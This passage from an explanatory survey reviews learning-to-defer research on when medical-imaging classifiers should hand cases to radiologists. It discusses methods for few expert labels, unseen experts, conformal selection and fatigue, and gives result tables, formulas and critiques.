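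Choosing which cases the experts read can reduce the number they need to label. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) presents active learning methods, which pick cases for the expert to label so that the system can learn from as few as possible. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) extends this approach to several experts. If the best available rule makes almost no errors, the paper's theoretical limit on the number of questions grows roughly with the square root of the number of training cases. The number would grow in direct proportion if the system asked every expert about every case.

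Another way is to have a model guess the missing decisions. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, first train a network on the true labels to extract useful features from the images. They then use the expert's few available readings to train a second model, which predicts from those features whether the expert will be right. This model generates artificial decisions for all the other images, and an ordinary L2D system trains on the real and artificial decisions together.

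The method was tested on real readings by one radiologist, who had looked for airspace opacity in 2,350 chest X-rays. With 12 readings, six for each answer, Mozannar and Sontag's L2D method reached 99.1% of the accuracy it had with the full set. It also did better than either the radiologist or the classifier alone. By comparison, Mozannar and Sontag once used 5,000 labeled images to model an expert.

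The model that predicted the radiologist's correctness may have learned mainly that this radiologist is usually right, rather than what the radiologist's strengths are. Its F0.5 score was about 92 out of 100 with 8 readings and still about 92 with 500. A model that always predicted "right" would also score about 92 for a reader who is right 90% of the time. The method builds a separate model for each expert, so a newcomer who supplied 12 readings would still have to wait for the hospital to train a new system.

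*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) presents a method for training with several experts who have each read only some of the cases. The method first estimates the missing decisions and which expert, or the classifier, should take each case. It then retrains the models of the experts, the classifier and the part that assigns cases, treating those estimates as data, and repeats both steps. Each round should improve the estimates for the next.

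The table shows system accuracy in percent, averaged over all coverage levels, for different shares of missing expert decisions. The annotators for Chaoyang and MiceBone were real people.

| Images and experts | None missing | 30% missing | 50% missing | 70% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2 simulated | 75.4 | 73.3 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| Chaoyang, 2 real | 89.5 | 90.5 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| MiceBone, 8 real | 79.6 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 83.1 |

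With 70% of decisions missing, a simple method that ignored the gaps scored 67.7, 87.1 and 81.3. Oddly, accuracy on MiceBone rose when decisions were missing. Nguyen and colleagues explain that some annotators performed differently on the training and test images. With complete data, the system relied too heavily on whoever had done best in training, so removing some decisions reduced a form of overfitting.

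This method also needs one model per expert, so it can't handle a new expert. Nguyen and colleagues suggest replacing the separate models with a single model that takes in a description of the expert based on a set of decisions, much as L2D-Pop does.

Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) built such a system in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*. An encoder with attention turns each expert's context set into a description, which a single model uses to predict whether that expert would be right on any other image. The model also learns from images the expert has not read. It makes a prediction on a lightly altered copy of each image, and if its confidence is at least 95%, it is trained to give the same prediction on a heavily distorted copy. The trained model then generates a full set of artificial decisions, or pseudo-labels, for every expert. If it predicts that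 the expert would be right, the pseudo-label is the true label. Otherwise, it is a random wrong label. L2D-Pop trains on these pseudo-labels and reuses the encoder to adapt to new experts.

The ten simulated experts were always right on eight of ten classes, or 34 of 43 for traffic signs, and always wrong on the rest. Each supplied 100 real decisions, or 86 for traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, this meant 1,000 decisions in place of 450,000. The resulting system accuracies, in percent, were:

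| System | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 76.3 | 90.4 | 74.8 |
| Average expert | 85.8 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.8 | 92.5 | 91.6 |
| Set encoder | 89.1 | 93.2 | 92.9 |
| Set encoder with attention | 88.8 | 93.1 | 92.9 |

Ramgolam and colleagues report that these results nearly match what the same systems achieve with all the true decisions, and that 50 decisions per expert are enough to close most of the gap. Attention did not improve the results here, probably because the experts' strengths followed the class labels exactly and a plain average could capture them. As in the original L2D-Pop tests, five of the ten test experts had also appeared in training. The other five can't have been very different from the training experts on the two ten-class tasks, because any two experts who each know eight of ten classes must share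 at least six.

Much of the improvement over the classifier comes from the average-expert system. On CIFAR-10, it scored 9.5 points higher than the classifier, and adapting to the individual expert with a set encoder added another 3.3. This makes sense because experts who are right about 80% of the time are worth consulting on many images, even when the system doesn't know which expert is available.

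When the experts were weaker, each knowing only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, all four systems were less accurate than the classifier alone: the average-expert system by 11.8 points, fine-tuning by 12.3, the set encoder by 0.9, and the set encoder with attention by 3.6. Each system could have matched the classifier by never deferring, so either the rejectors deferred too often or the joint training weakened the classifiers. Tailor and colleagues' experts at p = 0.1 were almost as weak, and they mainly compared their system with an average-expert system. Being more accurate than that system does not establish that consulting the expert was better than using the AI alone.

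Pseudo-labels also depend on experts making consistent errors. Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a clean starting set, in which an expert is always right or always wrong on a given kind of image. Their simulated experts were designed to meet this condition. The two CIFAR-100 experts in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment did not meet it, because they made random errors on half the images in their weak groups. With 30% of decisions missing, using pseudo-labels gave an average accuracy of about 67%, compared with 72.8% for the simple method that ignored the missing decisions. A radiologist who misses three fractures in ten, with no visible pattern, would cause the same problem.

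## What happens when the new expert is unlike anyone in training?

Many of the new experts in Tailor and colleagues' tests of L2D-Pop had the same specialty as someone in the training group, but a hospital can't count on that. If it trained its system without a neuroradiologist, the first one to cover a shift is an out-of-distribution expert, meaning an expert whose pattern of strengths did not occur among the training experts.

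Joshua Strong and four colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this situation and proposed a method for handling it in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, a preprint posted in February 2025 and revised in May. According to ML Anthology, the same five researchers published a further paper on the idea, *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

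### Holding out whole specialties

The preprint uses four sets of medical images: skin lesions (7 classes), blood cells (8), retinal scans (4) and liver tumors (11). The team divided the classes of each set into two groups and simulated a specialist for each class using Tailor and colleagues' method. A low overlap probability p therefore again means narrow specialists.

The researchers then trained each system twice, once with the specialists it would later work with and once with only those from the other group. The test experts were the same both times, so a fall in accuracy must come from the change of training experts. The classifier could learn every class in both cases, but in the second case no training expert had been especially good at the classes the test experts specialized in.

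Each test expert supplied a context set with an average of 15 example decisions per class. Several specialists were available at once, and the system sent each deferred case to the one with the highest priority, defined as the defer score minus the highest score for any diagnosis. This is easier than working with a single radiologist on call, because the system can choose which expert to use as well as which cases to defer.

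The main measure is system accuracy averaged over every possible deferral budget. The researchers ranked the cases by priority, deferred the top 1%, the top 2% and so on up to 100%, measured accuracy each time and took the mean. Accuracy starts at the classifier's own level when no cases are deferred and ends at the experts' level when all of them are. If the classifier were right 95% of the time and the experts 34%, picking cases and experts at random would make accuracy fall in a straight line from 95% to 34% as the budget grew, averaging about 65%.

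The table gives the preprint's results, in percent, for the most specialized experts (p = 0.2). "Familiar" means the system trained with the test experts, and "new" means it trained only with the other specialists.

| Images | L2D-Pop, familiar | L2D-Pop, new | Average expert, new | Expert-agnostic, familiar | Expert-agnostic, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 74 | 65 | 65 | 76 | 75 |
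| Blood cells | 82 | 65 | 65 | 82 | 83 |
| Retinal scans | 70 | 62 | 62 | 69 | 69 |
| Liver tumors | 84 | 66 | 65 | 85 | 82 |

When the experts had new specialties, L2D-Pop did about as well as the average-expert system, so its context sets had become almost useless. (This system was trained on the experts' most common answer to each image, rather than on the share who were right.) The expert-agnostic method lost at most 3 points. On blood cells it scored 83% to L2D-Pop's 65%, which is the "28% relative improvement" in the preprint's abstract.

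L2D-Pop failed because, after training on other specialties, it matched images to experts no better than random assignment would. Averaged over all budgets, the experts were right on 34% of the images it sent them. A specialist at p = 0.2 would be right on the same share of all images if the 11 liver classes were equally common. With the expert-agnostic method, the experts were right on 75% of the images they received. Even perfect matching would give only about 86%, again assuming equally common classes, because the five test specialists covered just five of the 11.

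The gap between the methods shrinks as the experts become more alike. At p = 0.5, the expert-agnostic method led L2D-Pop by 5 to 12 points when experts had new specialties. At p = 0.8, it led by at most 3 points, because an expert who is right in more than 80% of all cases is a reasonable choice even if the system has misidentified their specialty.

The averages overstate what most hospitals would notice. A hospital with experts as weak as those at p = 0.2 would defer few cases, yet the measure gives deferring 90% of cases as much weight as deferring 10%. If a hospital defers at most 10% of cases, its accuracy can differ from that of the classifier alone by no more than 10 points, whichever cases it defers.

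L2D-Pop trained on only two to six experts for the tests with new specialties, compared with ten in Tailor and colleagues' tests. A larger and more varied training group would cover more specialties, so these results are closer to a worst case than to a typical shift change.

In another comparison, an ordinary multi-expert system with a separate output for each specialist scored only 66% on blood cells at p = 0.2, even though it was tested with the same specialists it had trained on. The specialists were right on 39% of the cases it sent them, roughly what random assignment would give. This baseline may have been poorly trained, because a system given each specialist's decisions on the training images should have learned who was good at what. L2D-Pop did much better with familiar specialists, so poor training is a less likely explanation for its drop with new ones.

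### Shortcuts tied to particular classes

To find out why L2D-Pop failed, the researchers plotted the descriptions it had built of four retinal specialists, two from training and two new. The training experts' descriptions formed clear clusters, and the new experts' descriptions fell inside those clusters instead of forming their own. When the classifier predicted a disease that was training expert B's specialty, L2D-Pop gave new expert D a priority of 0.42. A priority of zero or more means deferral, so D would have received the case because of a resemblance to B. The expert-agnostic method gave D a priority of −0.95. The preprint offers this explanation as a hypothesis, based on a plot and a few examples.

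*Identity-Free Deferral* traces the problem to the design of L2D-Pop's network, which receives information about each class in a fixed position. The network can therefore learn what the paper calls shortcuts, which are rules that apply to only one class.

Suppose a hospital's training group includes fracture specialists but nobody who is good at lung nodules (small round spots that can be early cancers). Some training experts read fractures very well and others don't, so the rejector learns to check an expert's record on fractures before deferring one. It doesn't learn to check their record on nodules, because everyone in training is equally mediocre at them. When a nodule specialist arrives and reads every nodule in the context set correctly, the rejector may still not defer nodules to them, or it may treat them like the most similar training expert and send them fractures.

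Now swap the words "fracture" and "nodule" in every record, including the classifier's outputs and the expert's answers. The nodule specialist becomes a fracture specialist, and the cases that should go to them are the same as before. The best rule has this property because it compares two quantities that don't depend on names. Write a_k for the expert's accuracy on cases of class k. If that accuracy is the same for all images in a class, the expert's chance of being right is

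q(x) = P(1|x) · a_1 + … + P(K|x) · a_K.

Renaming the classes only reorders the terms and does not change c(x), the largest label probability. A rule that violates this symmetry must therefore be wrong for some expert.

The argument holds when the system knows the expert's accuracies, but when it has only a few examples, class names can provide useful information about radiologists in general. In Yu and colleagues' chest X-ray data, readers differed greatly in how well they judged airspace opacity but hardly at all on pneumothorax. A system that knew this could give more weight to a new expert's mistakes on opacity and mostly ignore those on pneumothorax. A rejector that can't tell the classes apart has to treat both kinds of mistake alike.

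In the preprint's simulations, ignoring the class names does not hurt performance, because every class has a specialist of the same kind. A new expert has the same pattern of accuracies as a training expert, attached to a different class, and a class-blind rejector can handle that difference. The simulations do not include other kinds of new expert, such as a generalist locum working with a system trained on a hospital's narrow specialists.

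### Describing an expert without class names

The expert-agnostic method replaces L2D-Pop's learned description with a tally. For each class, the system counts the n examples in the context set and the t that the expert got right. It starts from the assumption that every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and updates this with the counts. Statisticians call this a Beta-Binomial model. It gives

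estimated accuracy = (1 + t) / (2 + n)

variance = (1 + t) · (1 + n − t) / ((2 + n)² · (3 + n)).

An expert who reads all 15 fractures correctly gets an estimate of 94%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. An expert who reads 5 of the 15 correctly gets an estimate of 35%, with a standard deviation of 11 points. With no examples, the estimate is 50%, with a standard deviation of 29 points.

The rejector receives six numbers about two classes: the one the classifier ranks as most likely, and the one where the expert's estimated accuracy is highest. It doesn't see the image or the class names. The table shows these numbers for two invented specialists who each got 15 of 15 right in their own field and 5 of 15 in the other's.

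| Input to the rejector | Fracture specialist, probable fracture | Nodule specialist, probable nodule | Fracture specialist, probable nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probability for its top diagnosis | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Classifier's probability for the expert's best class | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Expert's estimated accuracy on the top diagnosis | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Variance of that estimate | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
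| Expert's estimated accuracy in their best class | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Variance of that estimate | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The first two columns are identical, so the rejector has to treat the two specialists the same way, even if no expert in its training data was good at nodules. The preprint's proof that its rejector is "expert-agnostic" rests entirely on the fact that a function gives the same output when it receives the same six numbers. *Identity-Free Deferral* keeps the approach, describing each input by its role, such as the classifier's top-ranked class, instead of by class name. It also proves that standard methods for learning about a population of experts generally lack this symmetry.

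The tally is quick to compute and is needed only once per expert, whereas L2D-Pop with attention processes the whole context set again for every new image. But unlike attention, a tally can't capture differences within a class, such as between wrist and hip fractures. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* acknowledges that its description of an expert may be coarser than a learned one.

### How many example decisions are enough?

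Three of the six inputs are about the expert's best class, so the system needs to identify it correctly. The preprint proves that it will do so with probability at least 1 − δ if every class has at least

n = ln(2K / δ) / (2 · (Δ / 2)²)

examples, where K is the number of classes and Δ is the gap between the expert's accuracy in their best class and in their second best. The proof first limits how far each measured accuracy is likely to stray from the true one. If none strays by as much as half the gap, the best class must come out on top.

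With 7 classes, 95% confidence and a gap of 20 percentage points, the formula gives 282 examples per class, or 1,974 in total. The experiments used 15 per class. The formula's number is always enough, but fewer examples can be enough too, because the formula covers every possible set of accuracies and treats errors in all classes as equally harmful.

The real chance of a mistake is easy to calculate for the simulated specialists because they are never wrong in their own class, so they always score 15 out of 15 there. The system can pick the wrong class only if a specialist also scores 15 out of 15 in another one.

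| p | Accuracy outside specialty | Examples per class that the formula asks for | Chance that another class ties at 15 out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31% | 24 | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 57% | 62 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 384 | 31% |

Fifteen examples per class were therefore plenty at the two lower settings. At p = 0.8, ties are common, but a wrong choice matters less because the expert is fairly accurate on every class.

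Real specialists make mistakes in their own field too. A radiologist might be right on 90% of fractures and 70% of each of six other conditions. With 15 examples per class, the system would identify fractures as the radiologist's best class only about 70% of the time, if it broke ties at random. Reaching 95% would take roughly 40 examples per class, far fewer than 282. But that is still about 280 warm-up readings across the seven conditions, too many to fit in before a shift.

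The examples also have to cover every class. A class with no examples has an estimated accuracy of 50%, so it would look like the expert's best class if they scored below 50% on all the others. Rare diseases would cause this problem if a hospital drew its warm-up scans at random.

### Starting from the expert's own assessment

The Beta-Binomial model can also start from an expert's own estimate of their accuracy on a class, rather than from complete ignorance. The expert also states how confident they are in that estimate, and the system treats the two figures together as a number of earlier readings. At the strength the preprint recommends, a claim of 95% accuracy made with 90% confidence counts as about seven readings, almost all of them correct.

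A statement about the expert's specialty gives the system something to use when a stand-in has not yet read any warm-up scans. In one simulation with skin lesions, the expert was right 95% of the time on one type of lesion and 40% of the time on the rest. An accurate statement about that specialty, given somewhat more weight, improved results as much as about 50 example decisions would have.

An expert's false claim about their own accuracy distorts the system's estimate until enough examples correct it. Suppose a radiologist claims 95% accuracy on nodules with 90% confidence but is right on only 40%. After 15 readings, 6 of them correct, the system would estimate their accuracy at 57%, compared with 41% without the claim. The effect fades as readings accumulate, as it did in the preprint's simulation with a false claim. But a hospital would rely on self-assessment most when it has few readings,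 which is when an error matters most. Martin's analysis of chest radiologists found that they differed in how closely their confidence matched their accuracy, so some would give the system a much better initial estimate than others.

A hospital could use the same mechanism to add what it knows about its radiologists in general. If they are usually right on 90% of pneumothoraces, it could set its initial accuracy estimate for every newcomer near that figure. This would restore some of the information the rejector loses by ignoring class names, without letting it learn shortcuts.

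### What the training loss rewards

In the blood cell test, training L2D-Pop takes about 48,000 expert decisions, because each of four experts would have to label 11,959 images and another 120 for a context set. The expert-agnostic method needs only the 480 decisions in the context sets.

It saves the rest by guessing when an expert would be right. The ordinary softmax loss raises the defer output on images that the expert read correctly. The new loss raises it on images whose true label is the expert's best class, b:

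− log p_y(x) − w · I(y = b) · log p_defer(x).

The weight w is the expert's estimated accuracy in that class minus one standard deviation, or zero if this is negative. An expert who answered 15 out of 15 correctly gets a weight of 0.89, while one who answered one out of one correctly gets 0.43. The subtraction makes the system rely less on experts it has little evidence about. In the preprint's tests, the subtraction made the method more robust to weak experts with uncertain records without lowering overall performance.

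The guess has an important side effect, which appears when the loss is averaged over many cases with the same image, as Mozannar and Sontag did for theirs. The true label is b in a share P(b|x) of these cases, so the defer output has a total weight of w · P(b|x). At the minimum, each output is in proportion to its weight:

p_k(x) = P(k|x) / (1 + w · P(b|x))

p_defer(x) = w · P(b|x) / (1 + w · P(b|x)).

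The classifier is still the best possible one, because its outputs are in the same order as the label probabilities. But the system now defers when

w · P(b|x) ≥ c(x).

The left side can almost never be as large as the right, because P(b|x) is one of the label probabilities and c(x) is the largest of them. The condition holds only if w equals 1 and b is the most likely diagnosis. With a finite context set, the estimated accuracy is always below 1 and w is lower still, so a system that minimized this loss perfectly would never defer a case on its own, however good the expert was.

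The ordinary loss gives the defer output a weight of q(x), the sum over all classes. The new loss keeps only one term of that sum, so it ignores the expert's accuracy outside their best class. For the fracture specialist and the probable fracture in the table, the sum is 0.70 × 0.94 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.76, assuming the specialist is also 35% accurate on whatever else the image might show. This is higher than the classifier's 0.70, so the case should go to the specialist. Under the new loss, the system compares only 0.89 × 0.70 = 0.62 with 0.70, so it keeps the case.

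The preprint's description of its theory fits this result. It states that with unlimited context data, minimizing the loss gives the best possible classifier and "a specific, interpretable deferral rule" that uses the expert's strongest area. It claims that the classifier is optimal but doesn't claim this for the deferral rule. The conference paper also uses an uncertainty-aware training objective that uses only context sets, but the derivation above applies to the preprint's formula.

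The method is therefore best understood as a way of ranking cases. A hospital decides that its specialist can take, say, 20% of the images, and the system sends the specialist the ones it ranks highest. The preprint measures performance this way, so a system that would never defer by default can still score well. In the ideal case, the ranking depends on w · P(b|x) / c(x). For the fracture specialist, this ratio is 0.89 on the probable fracture and 0.25 on the probable nodule, so the system correctly sends the fracture first.

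The ranking is less sensible among probable fractures. Whenever the expert's best class is also the most likely diagnosis, P(b|x) equals c(x) and the ratio is w. An image to which the classifier assigns a 99% probability of fracture therefore has the same priority as one to which it assigns only 40%, though the specialist would be much more useful on the second. In one of the preprint's illustrations, the system defers when the classifier is confident and its prediction matches the expert's specialty, but not when the classifier is uncertain and the expert is highly competent. Elsewhere, the preprint gives the opposite example of a good general rule, which is to defer when the classifier is uncertain and the expert is strong on the class it predicts.

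In the simulations, sending a specialist an obvious fracture does no harm because the specialist is never wrong about fractures. Deferring to a real specialist who misses one in ten fractures would make the system worse on images that the classifier gets right 99% of the time. A generalist who reads every class equally well has no true best class, so the ranking would send them cases from whichever class they happened to do best on in the context set.

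The loss also seems to leave out an expert's second specialty. Even so, the preprint reports that the method outperformed L2D-Pop on blood cells and liver tumors when simulated experts had several specialties. Its advantage was larger for new experts. The researchers credit the separate estimate for each class. A trained network need not follow the ideal rule exactly, and this may have helped.

A more direct rule could use the same estimates. It would multiply each label probability by the expert's estimated accuracy on that class, add up the results, and defer if the total is at least c(x). This needs no trained rejector, and because c(x) is the threshold, the hospital would not have to set a budget. The rule also passes the renaming test. However, it would depend heavily on the classifier's probabilities being accurate, while a trained rejector could learn to correct for some of their errors.

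The claims became more restrained between the two versions. The preprint's abstract reports that the method "significantly outperforms prior methods on unseen experts" and gives the 28% figure. The abstract of *Identity-Free Deferral* reports consistent improvements with unseen experts and gains with out-of-distribution ones, but gives no percentage. The paper's tests include medical images and ImageNet-16H, a set of images labeled by real people. The 2025 numbers should not be treated as results for the 2026 method.

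### Choosing an expert without training a rejector

One way to avoid the shortcuts a rejector can learn is to defer without training one. *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, by Tim Bary, Benoît Macq and Louis Petit, instead uses conformal prediction, which gives each image a set of plausible diagnoses. The method uses images with known labels to choose how sure the classifier must be to rule out a diagnosis, so that the set contains the true one at least, say, 95% of the time.

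If the set of plausible diagnoses contains only one, the system accepts it. If it contains several, the system sends the case to the expert who is best at telling them apart. To measure this, it uses each expert's assessment set, which contains cases they have already read. It keeps only the cases where both the true label and the expert's answer are among the plausible diagnoses, and calculates the share the expert got right. For an image that could show a fracture or a nodule, the system ignores how well each expert reads pneumonia.

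A new expert can join as soon as they have an assessment set, and experts' specialties don't have to resemble one another. Renaming the classes would make no difference either. The assessment sets contained 140 cases per expert for skin lesions (an average of 20 per class) and 800 per expert for CIFAR-10 (80 per class). These are larger than the preprint's context sets but much smaller than the 8,000 and 50,000 labels per expert that the trained L2D systems used.

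The method outperformed all four of these trained systems on skin lesions with two of the three classifiers tested. On CIFAR-10, it was competitive with them and reduced training time by a factor of about 100. The skin lesion experts were simulated, with accuracies from 14% (the same as guessing) to 80%. For CIFAR-10, the paper used answers from 2,571 people who had each labeled 200 images, and generated the training labels from their patterns of mistakes. None of these tests held out a specialty, because the method doesn't train on a group of experts that a newcomer could differ from.

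Replacing an expert can take more labels than the assessment alone. The researchers also used 700 labels per expert to choose the probability that the set of diagnoses contains the true one, which controls how often the system defers. A newcomer could start with 140 readings, but the system would then defer at a rate chosen for the previous team. Choosing the probability again would bring the total to 840 readings for skin lesions and 1,500 for CIFAR-10.

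The method's scores for experts can also be misleading. Suppose the plausible diagnoses are a fracture and a nodule, and two radiologists have each read 20 images of each condition. The first gets 32 of the 40 right and confuses the two conditions on the other 8, for a score of 80%. The second gets 20 right and calls the other 20 normal. Because "normal" is not a plausible diagnosis, the system excludes those 20 and scores this radiologist at 100%. It would then choose the second radiologist over the first, despite the second missing half of the disease. Restricting the experts' answers to the plausible diagnoses would fix this, but then a radiologist who saw something else could not report it.

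The method has a more basic limitation for a department with one radiologist on call. It decides whether to defer a case based only on how many diagnoses are plausible, without checking whether the radiologist is more likely to be right than the classifier. The expert's record affects only who receives a deferred case. With one person to choose from, the method therefore becomes a version of confidence-only deferral, and a weak stand-in receives the same difficult images as a strong one.

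## Can the system keep up as experts tire, change, arrive and leave?

A context set describes a radiologist at the time of the warm-up. If the same radiologist reads differently six hours later, the system faces the original mismatch again, although the name on the rota has not changed. Mou and colleagues add time to the usual rule:

defer when q_t(x) ≥ c(x),

where q_t(x) is the expert's chance of being right on case x at time t. The classifier correctness c(x) stays the same, because the link between images and diagnoses doesn't depend on the hour. As with a change of radiologist, the deferral decision should change only when q_t(x) moves from one side of c(x) to the other.

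### How much does a working day change a reader?

Mou and colleagues cite a mammography test by Alshabibi and colleagues (2020) as evidence of large changes in performance. In the test, 197 radiologists read sets of cases at workshops. Specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. It was higher again in the early afternoon and lower towards evening. The share of cancers found did not change significantly.

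A change of that size would alter the deferral rule. Suppose these readers detect 80% of cancers all day. The system should then send them mammograms with at least an 18% probability of cancer in the early morning, but only those with at least a 26% probability by late morning. On a mammogram with a 20% probability, the AI would be right 80% of the time if it answered "no", while the reader would be right 82% of the time at 9 am and 73% at 11 am.

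The test is weaker evidence that an individual reader changes from hour to hour. The analysis adjusted for the readers' experience and specialist training, which suggests that it compared different people reading at different hours. A third of the cases were malignant, far more than in ordinary screening.

Data from working screening programs show smaller changes, and in a different direction. *Time of day and mammographic reader performance* reports that sensitivity fell gradually through the day while specificity rose, both slightly. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) examined 2.9 million readings in Norway and found fewer positive readings, both true and false, later in a batch of mammograms. Both results look more like a rising threshold for calling a mammogram positive than a loss of skill, so the range of cases to defer moves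 down instead of shrinking.

Other kinds of scan do not follow this pattern. In *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting*, Becker, Woo and colleagues (2024) found that the suspicion scores given by 26 radiologists rose during the day by 0.005 points an hour on a five-point scale, or about 0.05 over ten hours. In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, the time of day had no statistically significant effect.

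The evidence is stronger for residents, doctors training as radiologists. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019), a review, describes a study of ten residents on shifts of more than ten hours. Their supervisors found major discrepancies in 2% of reports from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier in the shift. Health Imaging reports on an experiment by Zhan and colleagues that tested each of ten residents in two sessions at least three weeks apart. Third-year residents coped with fatigue better than second-years, and earlier work by the same team had found that fatigue affects residents more than fully qualified radiologists. People therefore differ in how much fatigue affects them, as well as in how well they read when fresh.

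The largest study of residents used 117,402 reports written at University Hospital Basel between 2017 and 2020. Vosshenrich and colleagues compared each resident's draft with the version a senior doctor had corrected, according to Health Imaging's *Workload fatigue is harming radiology residents' reporting*. The two versions differed more as the working day and the working week went on. Mou and colleagues add that similarity partly recovered around lunchtime, though less so towards the end of the week. Similar wording is only a rough sign of diagnostic accuracy, since a supervisor may rewrite a correct report.

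For qualified radiologists in ordinary practice, the time of day probably matters less than who is reading. A typical change within a day seems to be smaller than the 15-point range in sensitivity that covered the middle half of chest X-ray readers. But some individuals may decline sharply even when the average changes little, and a system that works with one person at a time would have to handle those cases.

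### Learning the pattern of a working session

Mou and colleagues propose two ways to track how an expert's performance changes over a session. The simpler one gives the network a separate defer output for each time step. All steps share one classifier, and training applies the softmax loss to the expert's decisions at each step, so the output for step 30 reflects how well the expert tends to perform at that step. If a session runs longer than any in the training data, the extra steps have no defer output of their own, though the system can reuse the last one.

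The other uses a recurrent network, which processes cases in order and carries forward a summary of the earlier ones. With each new image, it also receives a record of whether the expert was right the last time. This record covers every case during training, but in use the system sees results only for the cases it defers. Between deferrals, it keeps using the last result it saw.

The main test used CIFAR-10 and the 2,571 people who had each labeled 200 of its images. Mou and colleagues looked for annotators whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of the session to the second, found 18, and picked three:

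- **Annotator 454** was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply.
- **Annotator 1004** dropped to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120 and then recovered.
- **Annotator 54** improved early on, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered.

The researchers smoothed each person's record into a 50-step accuracy curve and trained a system on a simulated expert whose accuracy followed that curve. The table shows the system's accuracy in percent.

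| System | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary L2D | 90.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| One defer output per step | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Recurrent network | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Recurrent network, no feedback | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |

Both new methods helped most with annotator 454, whose accuracy showed the most lasting change. They deferred fewer images after the annotator's accuracy began to decline, while ordinary L2D deferred at the same rate throughout.

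Mou and colleagues then replaced the simulated answers with the annotators' real ones, in their original order. The recurrent network beat ordinary L2D by 3.8 points for annotator 454 (95% interval 1.7 to 6.0), by 1.8 for annotator 1004 (0.5 to 3.3) and by 0.8 for annotator 54 (−0.3 to 1.9). This is a useful check because real people find some images harder than others, which the simulated experts did not. But the accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers that the test replayed. The system had in effect learned in advance when annotator 454 would lose concentration, so the result does not show that it can predict a new session.

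The chest X-ray test needed more adjustment. The researchers based the shape of the drift on the weekly pattern of report similarity from the Basel residents. They scaled that pattern to run from 69.5% to 88.5%, the range of accuracies of three individual radiologists across five findings. This 19-point swing was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they doubled the differences between weekdays and multiplied the changes within each day by six, or by three for a second pattern from the emergency department. They limited the results to between 50% and 100%.

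With the amplified drift, the recurrent network raised the average area under the ROC curve over 14 findings from 0.792 to 0.836, and with the emergency pattern from 0.774 to 0.806. Mou and colleagues describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of real radiologists' performance. The failed attempt without amplification may be more informative for a hospital. There, the 19-point swing was larger than the change in the workshop test, but the best decisions stayed almost the same, presumably because the expert's accuracy seldom crossed the classifier's.

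### Would this help with a stranger?

Without feedback on whether the expert was right, the recurrent network loses at most 0.36 points and keeps between 89% and 98% of its gain over ordinary L2D. This suggests that the network mainly learned how a particular person's performance changes over time, which is of little use with someone whose habits it has never seen.

A deferral timetable learned from one annotator could work badly for another. A system trained on annotator 454 would defer readily up to about image 120 and much less after that. Annotator 1004 performed worst between images 100 and 120 and then recovered, so the system would send this person many images during the lapse and few afterwards. Mou and colleagues did not test such a swap.

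They did test smaller unexpected changes. In one experiment, the expert's accuracy dropped 15 points below the usual curve for five steps. The recurrent network's lead over ordinary L2D shrank from 3.3 to 2.4 points for annotator 454, from 2.2 to 0.7 for annotator 1004 and from 0.9 to about 0.2 for annotator 54. Feedback helped more here than in the main test, adding between 0.2 and 0.6 points, but it made up for only part of the loss. In another experiment, the session ran ten steps longer than in training. When annotator 54's accuracy was also 10 points lower than at the end of the original session, the recurrent network did 1.6 points worse than ordinary L2D.

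A single right-or-wrong result reveals little about a person, so a network fed one result at a time can't be expected to learn quickly how a new expert performs. Mou and colleagues suggest combining their method with the one Tailor and colleagues designed for new experts. The combined system would train on many people's sessions, learn the common ways in which they tire, and infer from a few results which pattern a newcomer is following. Training it would require timed records from many radiologists over whole shifts.

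### When reading cases is what tires the expert

In the experiments above, the expert tires as time passes, however few cases the system sends. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead assume that fatigue depends on how many cases the expert has read. Each deferral then makes the expert slightly worse on later cases, an effect the usual rule ignores.

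Suppose a shift brings 120 easy cases and 60 hard ones in random order. The AI is right on 90% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones. The radiologist is right on 95% of either kind for the first 60 cases they read, and on 75% after that. The ordinary rule defers every case on which the radiologist is currently more accurate than the AI, so the radiologist reads the first 60, about 40 easy and 20 hard. After that, the AI handles the easy cases and the tired radiologist reads the remaining 40 hard ones. Overall accuracy is 88.3%. If the AI had handled every easy case from the start, the radiologist could have read all 60 hard ones while fresh, and accuracy would have been 91.7%.

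Zhang and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the system to find such plans. The system tries out sequences of decisions and learns from the total number of correct answers. Its inputs are the current image and the number of cases deferred so far. A penalty keeps the share of deferred cases near a chosen target.

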